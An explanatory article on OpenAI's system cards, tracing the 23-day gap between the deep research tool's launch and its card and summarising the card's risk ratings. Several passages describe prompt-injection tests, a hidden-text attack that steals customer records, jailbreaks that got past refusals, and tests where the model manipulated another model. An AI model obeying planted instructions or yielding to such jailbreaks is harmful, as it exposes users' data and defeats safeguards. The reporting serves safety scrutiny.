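# OpenAI system cards published weeks after product launch

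## What is a system card, and how does OpenAI release a product in stages?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model or product for safety, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, regularly publishes cards for its new systems, but not always at launch. It released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes a report with citations, to its first paying customers on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February. It released the GPT-4o model in May 2024 and published that card in August. OpenAI timed the deep research card to the tool's wider rollout, while critics hold that a card should appear before anyone outside the company has access. Much of the disagreement is about which day counts as the release, because OpenAI often opens a product to one group of users at a time.

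### From model cards to system cards

The practice goes back to a proposal by nine researchers, most of them at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages, called a model card. The card would state who built the model and when, which uses the builders intended and which they advised against, what data they had tested it on, and how its performance differed between groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. The researchers' main example of why such a record was needed was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and such errors came to light only once the products were in use. The researchers argued that buyers had no way to understand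 a model's systematic effects before deploying it. The card was therefore meant to accompany the model, because its reader would still be deciding whether and how to use the model.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership: machine-learning specialists, other developers, software engineers, policymakers, organisations considering a purchase, and people affected by a model's outputs. A later paper, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), notes a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The same worry applies to OpenAI's cards, which are much longer than two pages and full of benchmark scores. OpenAI says in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the cards are meant to inform readers about the main factors in a system's behaviour, "especially in areas pertinent for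 responsible usage".

The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages. In a footnote, OpenAI credits earlier "model cards and system cards" and explains that the "system" includes the safeguards around a model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card covers twelve areas of risk, from convincing falsehoods to weapons. For many of them, it compares an early version of GPT-4 that had few safety measures with the version OpenAI launched. More than 50 outside experts tested the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

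OpenAI released the GPT-4 system card with the model, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) refers to it as "the system card accompanying this release". In the report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety, so the card was the fullest public account of how OpenAI had judged the model's risks.

Later cards follow a fairly steady pattern. They describe the training data in general terms, then the red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave unsafely. Then, for each risk, they give a description, the countermeasures and a test result. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), for example, covers the risk that the model might identify a private person from a recording of their voice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, and reports that its score for refusing when it should rose from 0.83 in an early version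 to 0.98 in the deployed one. In a separate part of the card, OpenAI applies its own policy to the most severe risks.

### The Preparedness Framework in February 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating a model's severe risks and deciding whether to release it. When deep research launched, the version in force was the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), from December 2023. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. OpenAI tracked four risk categories and rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each. The boundary between Medium and High mattered most for customers, because the policy did not allow OpenAI to release a model rated above Medium.

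| Category | Medium: OpenAI could release the model | High: OpenAI could not release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Gives such help to anyone with basic training in the field, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat |
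| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches the persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or handles well-specified coding tasks in a small test setting | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

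OpenAI itself called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

Each rating came in two forms. The pre-mitigation rating described a model that lacked the released product's safety training and safeguards and that testers had tuned to bring out its most dangerous abilities. The post-mitigation rating described the model with those protections in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore still be released if refusals, filters and monitoring lowered its rating enough.

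OpenAI noted that restricting a model to "trusted parties" might itself work as a mitigation, so a narrow release could be part of the safety case. It also defined deployment, in a footnote, as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which is broad enough to include a sale to a single tier of subscribers. On this reading, a model needed its Medium rating before any outside customer used it.

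The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members from across the company. In early 2025 its formal role was advisory. The group's chair passed a recommendation to the leadership, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The leadership could also decide without the group. In practice, according to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a specialist team matched test results to provisional risk levels, and the group then determined the level for each category. By February 2025 the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose formation OpenAI had announced in May 2024, could also delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, so outsiders usually learn the ratings and the evidence for them from the system card.

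OpenAI loosened the release rule in April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels, no longer tracks persuasion, and allows OpenAI to release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI broadly deployed GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, in September 2026.

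### Who gets a product first

A staged rollout opens a product to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. OpenAI's own employees usually get access first, followed by outside testers. These include individual red teamers, research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and the US and British government AI safety institutes, both of which evaluated OpenAI's o1 model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries. Ten of them tested early versions, and later groups of 30 and 65 tested versions with more safeguards. In the last phase, testers used the model through the iPhone app, as a customer would.

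In early 2025, OpenAI often released expensive new tools first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, then to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and finally to free users. This order was common but not fixed, and some products skipped tiers. OpenAI also offered an API, a programming interface that lets other companies build its models into their own software. It could open the API before the consumer tiers, at the same time or much later.

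First outside access is the first day that people other than the developer and its testers can use a product. This excludes red teamers, who get early access to find faults before customers do, but includes Pro subscribers. OpenAI did not vet Pro subscribers or ask them to test anything, and anyone willing to pay $200 could use the product on the first day. However, the price kept the group small, and writers covering these launches disagree on whether a product at this stage is in limited release or simply on sale.

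### Testing, approval and publication

Safety testing, the decision to release a product and the publication of the test results can happen weeks or months apart, but arguments about late system cards often treat them as one event.

Testing is spread over months. Outside experts began work on GPT-4 in August 2022, and OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. With GPT-4o, testing overlapped with the launch. External red teamers had access from early March to late June 2024, although the first customers had the model in May. Red teaming of the API was continuing when OpenAI published the card on 8 August. This is partly because OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features before its voice features, and the card concentrates on voice.

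Publication is the only step of the review whose date anyone can check. The framework of the time required approval before deployment, but the decision was internal, and the public normally saw only the resulting launch.

A late card does not by itself show late testing. For deep research, OpenAI reports that it evaluated the model throughout training, made a final sweep before launch, and completed its governance reviews before Pro users had access. After Pro users had access, it says, it used the time before the broader release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". This is the company's own account, and it appeared in the late card, so customers in the first weeks could not read the results or judge whether the early tests were sufficient. Prompt publication also proves little about the quality of testing, since a developer can publish a card on launch day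 after a few hurried checks.

Publication lag is the number of days from first outside access to a product until OpenAI publishes the system card. The count stops at the first published version because OpenAI may keep editing a card. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a web page with a change log. OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. When OpenAI documents a product in such an appendix, the count stops on the day the appendix is published, because the original card did not cover that product.

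When to start the count is more contentious. Suppose a company opens a tool to its most expensive tier on 3 June, publishes the card on 20 June and opens the tool to all other subscribers on 21 June. The publication lag is 17 days if counted from first outside access, but the card is a day early if counted from the wider release. Both counts are correct. Top-tier subscribers could use the tool for more than two weeks before the card was published, while other subscribers could read the card before they had access.

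## What happened between deep research's launch and its system card?

OpenAI first released deep research outside the company on 2 February 2025, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February, the same day it opened the tool to its cheaper paid plans. In between, OpenAI extended the tool to Europe, issued a four-sentence safety note, and promised a system card twice, in slightly different words.

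### What the tool does

Deep research is a tool for questions that would take a person hours of searching. A user types a question, attaches any files, and can do other things while the model works. The model plans a search, opens web pages and PDFs, tries another approach when one fails, and writes Python code when it needs a calculation or a graph. After 5 to 30 minutes it returns a report with citations. In its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI recommended the tool for work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for people choosing a car or a fridge.

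OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. According to the system card, the tasks required browsing, and a second model scored the results against known answers or a list of criteria.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3 adapted for browsing. o3 is one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI had not yet released it in February. OpenAI's API changelog lists o3 under 16 April, so Pro subscribers were using a version of the model ten weeks before developers could buy it under its own name. OpenAI had released a smaller related model, o3-mini, on 31 January and had published a system card for it by the time deep research launched.

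Deep research was a clear advance in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, it answered 26.6% correctly, against 9.1% for the earlier reasoning model o1. Deep research had an advantage in this comparison because it could browse the web and run code during the test. OpenAI published these scores in the launch post, along with results from a second public benchmark and from its own tests of expert-level tasks, but it included no safety test results.

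### The launch on 2 February

OpenAI discussed safety in three sentences near the end of the post. It said that in the following weeks and months it would be "closely monitoring the current release" and doing more rigorous testing. It linked this to iterative deployment, its principle of releasing systems gradually and using what it learns from real use to improve safeguards. If the safety checks continued to meet its standards, it expected to open the tool to Plus subscribers "in about a month". A separate passage on limitations said that deep research could invent facts, mistake rumour for authoritative information and sound more certain than it should. The original text did not include a risk rating or mention a system card.

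Only Pro subscribers had access at first, with up to 100 queries a month. Plus and Team subscribers were to follow, and then Enterprise customers. OpenAI said it limited access because long searches use a lot of computing power, and announced that a cheaper version on a smaller model was coming. In a launch announcement that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *We're in Deep Research*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected about 10 queries a month for Plus users and "a very small number" for free users.

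The slow rollout thus had at least two causes. OpenAI would have had reason to start with the small group of Pro subscribers even if it had completed every safety check before 2 February, so the gap before the wider release cannot be treated as time set aside only for safety.

At least one outsider had the tool before the launch. Mowshowitz quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who reported having access since the previous Friday. People with advance access count as testers here, so the 23 days begin on Sunday, the day of the launch.

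### The safety note and the European extension

Observers, including former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, immediately noticed that the card was missing. On 3 February OpenAI added a note to the launch post and sent the same text as its formal statement to Mowshowitz, who had asked for an explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had put the early version of o3 through safety testing, Preparedness Framework evaluations and governance reviews, and had rated it Medium. It said it had also tested the added risks of web browsing and introduced new safeguards. It said it would keep testing and monitoring "the current limited release", and would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

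The note stated that the model had been rated and when the card would be published, but it did not give the model's score in any of the four risk categories, describe the new safeguards, or report how often they failed.

On 5 February, OpenAI opened deep research to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It did not publish a system card with this expansion, which was consistent with its 3 February note tying the card to a cheaper subscription tier, not to new countries.

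OpenAI repeated the promise on 7 February, in an update on its voluntary commitments that it prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris. This time it wrote that it would share the card "before we expand access". "Before" is stricter than the earlier note's "when", and "expand access" could cover more than the move to Plus. Read literally, the phrase would even cover the European extension, which had already happened. OpenAI presumably meant the same event both times.

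Saahil Gupta started a Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card* (2025), which fifteen people supported. It mentions the European extension, so it was written after that. Gupta asked why OpenAI was delaying safety documentation for a tool it had already deployed, and whether money was the motive. The petition called on OpenAI to publish the card at once, assess the risks separately for each subscription tier, add safeguards and report regularly on new risks.

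There is no sign that the petition changed the card's publication date, although Change.org displays the petition as a "Victory". OpenAI had said at what point it would publish the card before Gupta wrote, and it kept to that plan. OpenAI also did not meet the demand for an assessment of each tier, since the card has one set of ratings for all users.

By 21 February, nineteen days after launch, OpenAI had added only the notes of 3 and 5 February to the launch post. It included the overall rating of Medium but still no safety test scores.

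### The wider release on 25 February

On 25 February OpenAI gave deep research to Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, with 10 queries a month each, and raised the Pro limit from 100 to 120. It released the system card alongside these changes, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025). The rollout came a few days sooner than the planned "about a month", and Enterprise customers got access at the same time as Plus and Team instead of after them. Altman had forecast the Plus limit at the launch, which suggests that OpenAI based it on computing cost and not on the testing done in the intervening weeks.

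The card was published on the same day that Plus subscribers got access, but the date doesn't show which happened first. Either way, subscribers had little or no time to study a long technical document before they could use the tool.

According to the card's introduction, the main safeguards OpenAI added before Pro users had access were stronger protection for personal information published online and training to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. During the early testing, OpenAI also found ways to improve its methods, so it used the weeks before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing".

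In that passage, OpenAI did not name the risks the second round covered or state whether the extra tests led to any change in the product. The results tables are undated, so a reader cannot separate what OpenAI knew on 2 February from what it learned while customers were already using the tool. The card also contains no figures on what OpenAI found by monitoring those customers, although it had promised close monitoring at launch. On the web page introducing the card, OpenAI describes the contents as safety work "carried out prior to releasing deep research". For the second round, that is true only if the release is the one on 25 February.

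The time between access and publication differed widely between groups of users:

| Users | First access in 2025 | Allowance at first access | When OpenAI published the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 2 February | 100 queries a month | 23 days later |
| Pro, in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 5 February | 100 queries a month | 20 days later |
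| Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu | 25 February | 10 queries a month | The same day |
| Free | 24 April | 5 queries a month | 58 days earlier |
| API customers | 24 June | Payment by volume of text | 119 days earlier |

### Free users and developers

Deep research remained a ChatGPT feature for four more months before OpenAI added it to the API. During that time OpenAI was rethinking how it assessed persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or actions on a large scale. It explained in the card that its tests measured how convincing a text was, whereas real influence operations also depend on personalisation, wide distribution and repeated contact. It had rated deep research Medium in this category and argued that anyone planning a mass campaign would prefer a cheaper and faster model, because the tool was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits.

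That part of the card does not mention the API, so it is not evidence that concern about persuasion kept the model out of the API. But API access would weaken the argument that deep research is unsuitable for use at scale. The low monthly limits applied to ChatGPT subscriptions, while a company using the API can start searches automatically from its own software and pay for each one.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its usage rules for its models. By the API release in June, the framework therefore no longer required a persuasion rating that could have held the release back.

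Free users got deep research on 24 April, with five queries a month. OpenAI made this possible with a lightweight version that ran on o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. The company also raised the monthly limit to 25 queries for Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to 250 for Pro subscribers. Once subscribers used up their queries on the full version, OpenAI switched them to the lightweight one.

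OpenAI did not mention a new or revised card in its note on the change. Its safety website lists the deep research card with one date, 25 February 2025, and no record of an update. Free users could read the card eight weeks before they had the tool, but OpenAI had run the card's tests on a version of o3, not on the o4-mini version that made free access possible. Counting days alone would miss that an early card is less useful to customers whose product runs on a different model.

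The API release followed in June 2025. OpenAI's API changelog lists it under 24 June, although the names of the two models include the date 26 June. The announcement, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, described them as the same models that ChatGPT used, one built on o3 and the other on o4-mini. The o3 version cost $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens. The o4-mini version cost a fifth as much. The announcement did not mention a system card either.

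Developers received the same models but a different system. In ChatGPT, another model first asks the user to clarify the question and then rewrites it as a more detailed request. The API leaves out both steps, though developers can add their own. They can also connect deep research to private company data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside sources. In February, the ChatGPT tool could reach only the open web and files the user had uploaded.

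Access to private data makes malicious instructions on web pages more dangerous. In its developer guide, *Deep research*, OpenAI gives the example of a company that uses the tool to research potential customers. An attacker creates a web page with invisible text that tells the model to include the customer's record in its next search. If the model obeys, the attacker receives the private data. OpenAI advises developers to connect only sources they trust, to keep logs, and to search the web first and consult private data in a separate step without web access.

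The guide gives practical advice but no test results. OpenAI had reported tests of malicious instructions in the system card, but for a tool without these private connections. In June 2025, a developer deciding whether to link deep research to customer records could read about the danger in the guide, but not how often such attacks succeeded.

The API versions lasted thirteen months. OpenAI shut both down on 23 July 2026, according to its *Deprecations* list, and recommends the GPT-5.6 Sol model instead.

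## What did the late card reveal?

Before the card appeared, the public had only an overall risk rating of Medium for deep research. In the card, OpenAI published ratings for each of the four risk categories and the test results behind them. Outsiders learned that deep research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expected its models to be able to help novices create biological threats soon.

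Deep research had a higher cybersecurity rating than o3-mini, but the overall ratings available in early February didn't show this because both were Medium. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published two days before deep research launched, rated that smaller model Low for cybersecurity and Medium in the other three categories. Deep research was Medium in all four.

### Cybersecurity

OpenAI measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable website, program or encrypted file to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI chose more than 100 public challenges, and its in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools. It made 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI used the results to calculate how often the model would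 find the flag at least once in 12 tries.

Twelve tries raise a score considerably. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would find the flag at least once about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). This is a fair way to judge the danger from a patient attacker, who can keep trying, but a poor guide to how reliable the model is. The results for the released version were:

| Level | Without browsing, 12 tries | With browsing, 12 tries | With browsing, 1 try | With browsing, 1 try, leaving out runs that found hints or answers |
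|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The browsing scores are inflated because the model could look up answers. OpenAI found that in many runs the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a write-up of the same challenge, a problem it calls contamination. A hacker attacking a new target has no such write-up, so these successes are not evidence of hacking ability.

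OpenAI repeated the analysis without those runs, using the single-try score because some challenges no longer had 12 usable runs. Success on college-level challenges fell by almost a third, from 56.8% to 39%, and success on professional-level challenges fell by two-fifths. The difference between the versions with and without browsing was now within the margin of error, and OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent benefit of browsing came from contamination. The correction may overcorrect slightly, because the model might have solved some of those challenges unaided.

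The one clue to this problem at launch was in a footnote to the announcement, where OpenAI mentioned that the answers to GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, had leaked widely online and that it had blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

The 91% figure is therefore the least informative in the table. The 55% without browsing matters more because it is nearly three times o1's score, although OpenAI warned that the o1 score might be too low. That score came from an earlier card with slightly older challenges. The improvement came from the underlying model, an early o3, not from the browsing that made deep research a new product. Readers of the card learned something about o3 seven weeks before its release. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI judged that the finished o3 did not reach High in cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement.

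Deep research stayed below the High threshold even when OpenAI counted the contaminated runs in the model's favour. But OpenAI did not state what score would count as High, so readers could not tell how close the model came.

In the same part of the card, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the release posed "a significant risk to the general public". This conclusion is about hacking, and OpenAI based it on the limits of the test. A capture-the-flag player has one clear task, a hint and the knowledge that a weakness exists, while a real attacker has to work out which weaknesses matter, combine several of them over a long operation and avoid detection. A score of 47% on professional challenges therefore does not show that the model could carry out a real attack, but it does not rule that out either. OpenAI called its results lower bounds, because better tools or prompts might bring out more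 ability, and it planned to build a realistic practice network to test whole attacks.

The scores are now out of date. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports GPT-5's results in elite capture-the-flag competitions. In one of the year's hardest, GPT-5 came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human participants and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

### Biology and the other severe risks

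OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It added that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats, which would count as High. It expected them to cross that line "in the near future". It said it was putting more work into safeguards and urged others to prepare too, for example by improving physical security for dangerous materials. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the warning "slightly unsettling" in *25th February 2025*, written on the day of publication.

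The test results behind the warning were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, deep research scored 72% with browsing, above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). Browsing added four percentage points. The questions were unpublished, so the model could not have looked up the answers as it could in the hacking challenges. On a harder test, in which it had to explain in its own words how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure, it scored 28% at best, compared with 42% for the median expert.

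Biosecurity experts also asked the version of deep research without safety training to devise new kinds of threat. Across 31 scenarios, it reasoned better than o1, but the experts judged none of its answers to be both novel and technically feasible. A second group of experts thought deep research would not fully enable an average novice, though they had made only limited use of it.

OpenAI's most sensitive test consisted of detailed questions about creating biological threats. The version without safety training scored above 20% in every part, while the released version refused and scored 0% on the steps that involve physical work. The released version still answered laboratory questions that were less plainly dangerous, and got 55% right on a virology test in which every model beat the average human score. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the refusals on the sensitive test withstood deliberate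 attempts to bypass them.

Within five months, OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research with Operator, a tool that carries out tasks in a web browser. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry because it could potentially help a novice cause severe biological harm.

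OpenAI believed that deep research could not meaningfully help with nuclear or radiological weapons, but it had tested without classified information and said this limited its assessment.

Deep research was much better at writing persuasive arguments than at manipulating another model in conversation. When people compared its arguments with human replies from a Reddit debating forum, they found the model's more convincing about 80–90% of the time. In conversation, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word in 24% of games, compared with 62% for o3-mini, and got GPT-4o to make a payment in 36% of simulated scams.

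The Medium rating for autonomy rested mainly on coding. Deep research solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, well above o1's score. But it earned a bronze medal or better in only 11% of the machine-learning competitions OpenAI tested it on, and OpenAI concluded that it lacked the open-ended research ability that would merit a High rating.

### Everyday risks of the released tool

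The most useful results for the first customers were about the product itself, including its vulnerability to prompt injection, the use of malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material. OpenAI built a new test with five kinds of attack, including one that tried to make the model answer "hacked" and another that tried to make it recommend a particular website. In total, 30 of 986 text attacks succeeded before mitigation and 1 of 985 afterwards. Multimodal attacks, which were not limited to text, succeeded more often before mitigation (18 of 161), but only 1 of 181 succeeded afterwards. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test.

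All five attacks tried to corrupt the answer, and OpenAI published no success rate for attempts to steal a user's private information. Its main protection against such theft was to stop the model from constructing its own web addresses, which could carry stolen data. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said it had not run the browsing version on a test built from its internal code because it was concerned that the code might leak onto the internet. This may have been only routine caution, but Pro subscribers had been able to upload files to the browsing version since 2 February, and a company with confidential documents would have wanted to know about that concern.

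Another set of tests measured how well deep research followed OpenAI's rules on personal data, since a tool that gathers facts from many websites can easily build a profile of a private person. A version that OpenAI labelled "rails free" scored 0.69 on 55 hand-written cases and 0.78 on 200 computer-generated ones, while the other version scored 0.96 and 0.98. OpenAI did not define "rails free", which could mean the model without safety training or the released model with outer safeguards, such as the blocklist, switched off. Readers therefore cannot tell which protections raised the scores.

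Deep research was not OpenAI's most resistant model against misuse:

| Test (1.00 is the best score) | GPT-4o | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding prohibited content in response to standard requests | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Resisting well-known jailbreaks | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Staying safe on the hardest examples from o3-mini's red teaming | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Avoiding risky advice, such as help with planning an attack | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

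External red teamers got past some of deep research's refusals with jailbreaks that used role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One red teamer used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. The jailbreak score in the table is an average over all the attacks in a public test. OpenAI left out a stricter measure that counts only the most effective tenth of the attacks, because grading errors affect it more. A determined attacker would use the most effective attacks, so the average overstates how safe the model would be against one. On the other hand, deep research refused fewer harmless requests than o1 or GPT-4o did.

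Hallucination, the invention of false facts, was the risk customers were most likely to encounter. On a set of questions about people, deep research answered 86% correctly and hallucinated in 13% of cases, while o1 answered 55% correctly and hallucinated in 20%. OpenAI thought the 13% figure overstated the true rate because some of the answers in its test set were out of date. The test covered only people, but customers were getting long reports on all kinds of subjects.

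The card also reports a test for stereotyping in which some questions don't give enough information for an answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Deep research answered 63% of these correctly, compared with 96% for o1. This is consistent with the launch post's warning that the tool often failed to convey uncertainty.

Users had learned a good deal about the tool's accuracy before the card came out. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz collected their early reactions. One user who tried the tool on a specialist subject found about 90% of the report to be a coherent summary and 10% to be nonsense that a non-expert could not have recognised. Another gave it a legal complaint to answer and got weak arguments drawn from Reddit and from articles that lawyers write to attract clients. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI deep research agent a fallible tool* (12 February 2025) quoted a subscriber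 who found the tool often impressive but could not tell whether it had built the computational model it described. OpenAI's card contains no test for omissions. Willison pointed out that readers cannot easily notice what a report leaves out, though they can catch most invented facts by checking the references.

### What outsiders could have done with the card on 2 February

Publishing the card at launch would have helped some readers more than others. Customers could have decided more carefully what to upload and which claims to check. Some used the tool for serious matters immediately. Unutmaz, the immunologist with early access, consulted it on two cancer cases and praised both reports. Biosecurity officials would have gained little from three extra weeks, because securing laboratory materials is slow. Security specialists would have learned that OpenAI's newest model, already in use, had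 moved up a risk level.

The largest change would have been in the public argument. In early February, observers could discuss only the card's absence. Mowshowitz thought deep research was probably safe, but asked in *We're in Deep Research* how anyone outside would know. With the card, critics could have asked what score would have meant High, why there was no test of data theft, and whether the warning about biology called for stronger safeguards before the next model. Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should use deep research when testing other models, and the card's comparisons with and without browsing would have given him figures to use.

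An early card would have let readers examine OpenAI's reasoning, but they could not have checked most of the severe-risk results for themselves. OpenAI had built many of the tests in-house or with contractors, and it kept the questions private for the good reason that a browsing model could otherwise find the answers. No one outside its testing programme had access to the version of the model without safety training.

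The card doesn't date individual results. This matters more for the product tests than for the severe risks, because OpenAI had settled on the overall Medium rating by 3 February. If the 0.96 score on personal data includes improvements made in the weeks after 2 February, the first subscribers had weaker protection than the score indicates. The same uncertainty applies to the prompt injection results. OpenAI described the post-mitigation model as the "final launched" one but didn't say whether it had changed between the two releases.

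At launch, Miles Brundage asked whether OpenAI had so far run only automated tests and would begin red teaming later. The card describes external red teaming and thanks more than 30 people by name, but it does not give the dates of their work, which leaves his question unanswered.

Later changes to the card make it harder to tell what readers learned in February 2025. OpenAI still dates the current web version 25 February 2025, but it has replaced the original table of product risks and safeguards with one based on the April 2025 framework. The new table covers AI self-improvement and omits persuasion, although the text below it still reports a persuasion rating.

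### Evidence of harm during the 23 days

There is no known public report of serious harm from deep research between 2 and 25 February 2025. The nearest case in time appears in *Large language model developers*, part of the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures. Lawyers for the American businessman Mike Lindell reportedly used generative AI that month to draft a court brief with nearly 30 defective or invented citations, and a judge fined two of the lawyers $3,000 each. Deep research could make this kind of error, but the entry does not link the case to the tool.

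OpenAI's own investigations weakly support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases from the three months since its previous report in February, including propaganda campaigns, malware and job scams. None of them mentions deep research, but most of that period came after the card, and OpenAI usually wrote only that an offender had used "ChatGPT" or "our models". In one case, people running a fraudulent employment scheme used ChatGPT "as a research tool", which might have included deep research. In another, hackers linked to China gathered public information about US military networks, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

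The lack of known cases is consistent with OpenAI's view that the release posed no significant risk to the general public, but it is weak evidence because the period was short, there were relatively few users, and the gravest harms would be rare anyway. Smaller harms could also have gone unnoticed. Someone who compiled a profile of a private person would have had no reason to report it, and a user whose data leaked through a malicious web page might never have found out. OpenAI was in the best position to look for such cases because it was monitoring how people used the tool.

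## Which other OpenAI releases were documented late, and which on the first day?

OpenAI took longer to publish a system card for GPT-4o than for deep research. It opened GPT-4o to ChatGPT users and developers on 13 May 2024 and published the card 87 days later, on 8 August. GPT-4o and deep research are the only products in the table below with late cards. For the others, OpenAI either had a card ready at the first stage of release, even when that stage included only Pro subscribers, or published no separate card.

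The publication lag is the time between when people outside OpenAI first had access to OpenAI's own product and the publication of the first card, addendum or appendix that covers it. A lag of 0 means both happened on the same calendar day. The table covers major models and agents but not minor updates.

| Release | First outside access | Who had access first | Wider release | Card published | Publication lag in days |
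|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Plus subscribers, developers from a waiting list | July 2023, API without a waiting list | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with image input | 25 September 2023 | Plus and Enterprise customers | November 2023, API | 25 September 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, text and images | 13 May 2024 | ChatGPT users, including free users, and developers | Following weeks | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
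| GPT-4o, new voice mode | 30 July 2024 | A small group of Plus subscribers | Late September 2024, all Plus and Team subscribers | 8 August 2024 | 9 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Plus and Team subscribers, some developers | A week later, Enterprise and Edu | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the US | 17 July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent | 23 January 2025 | 0 |
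| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | ChatGPT users, some developers | February 2025, Enterprise | 31 January 2025 | 0 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Pro subscribers | 25 February 2025, other paid plans | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Pro subscribers, developers | The following week, Plus and Team | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Developers | 14 May 2025, ChatGPT subscribers | None | No card |
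| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, developers | A week later, Enterprise and Edu | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise customers | 3 June 2025, Plus | 16 May 2025, addendum | 0 |
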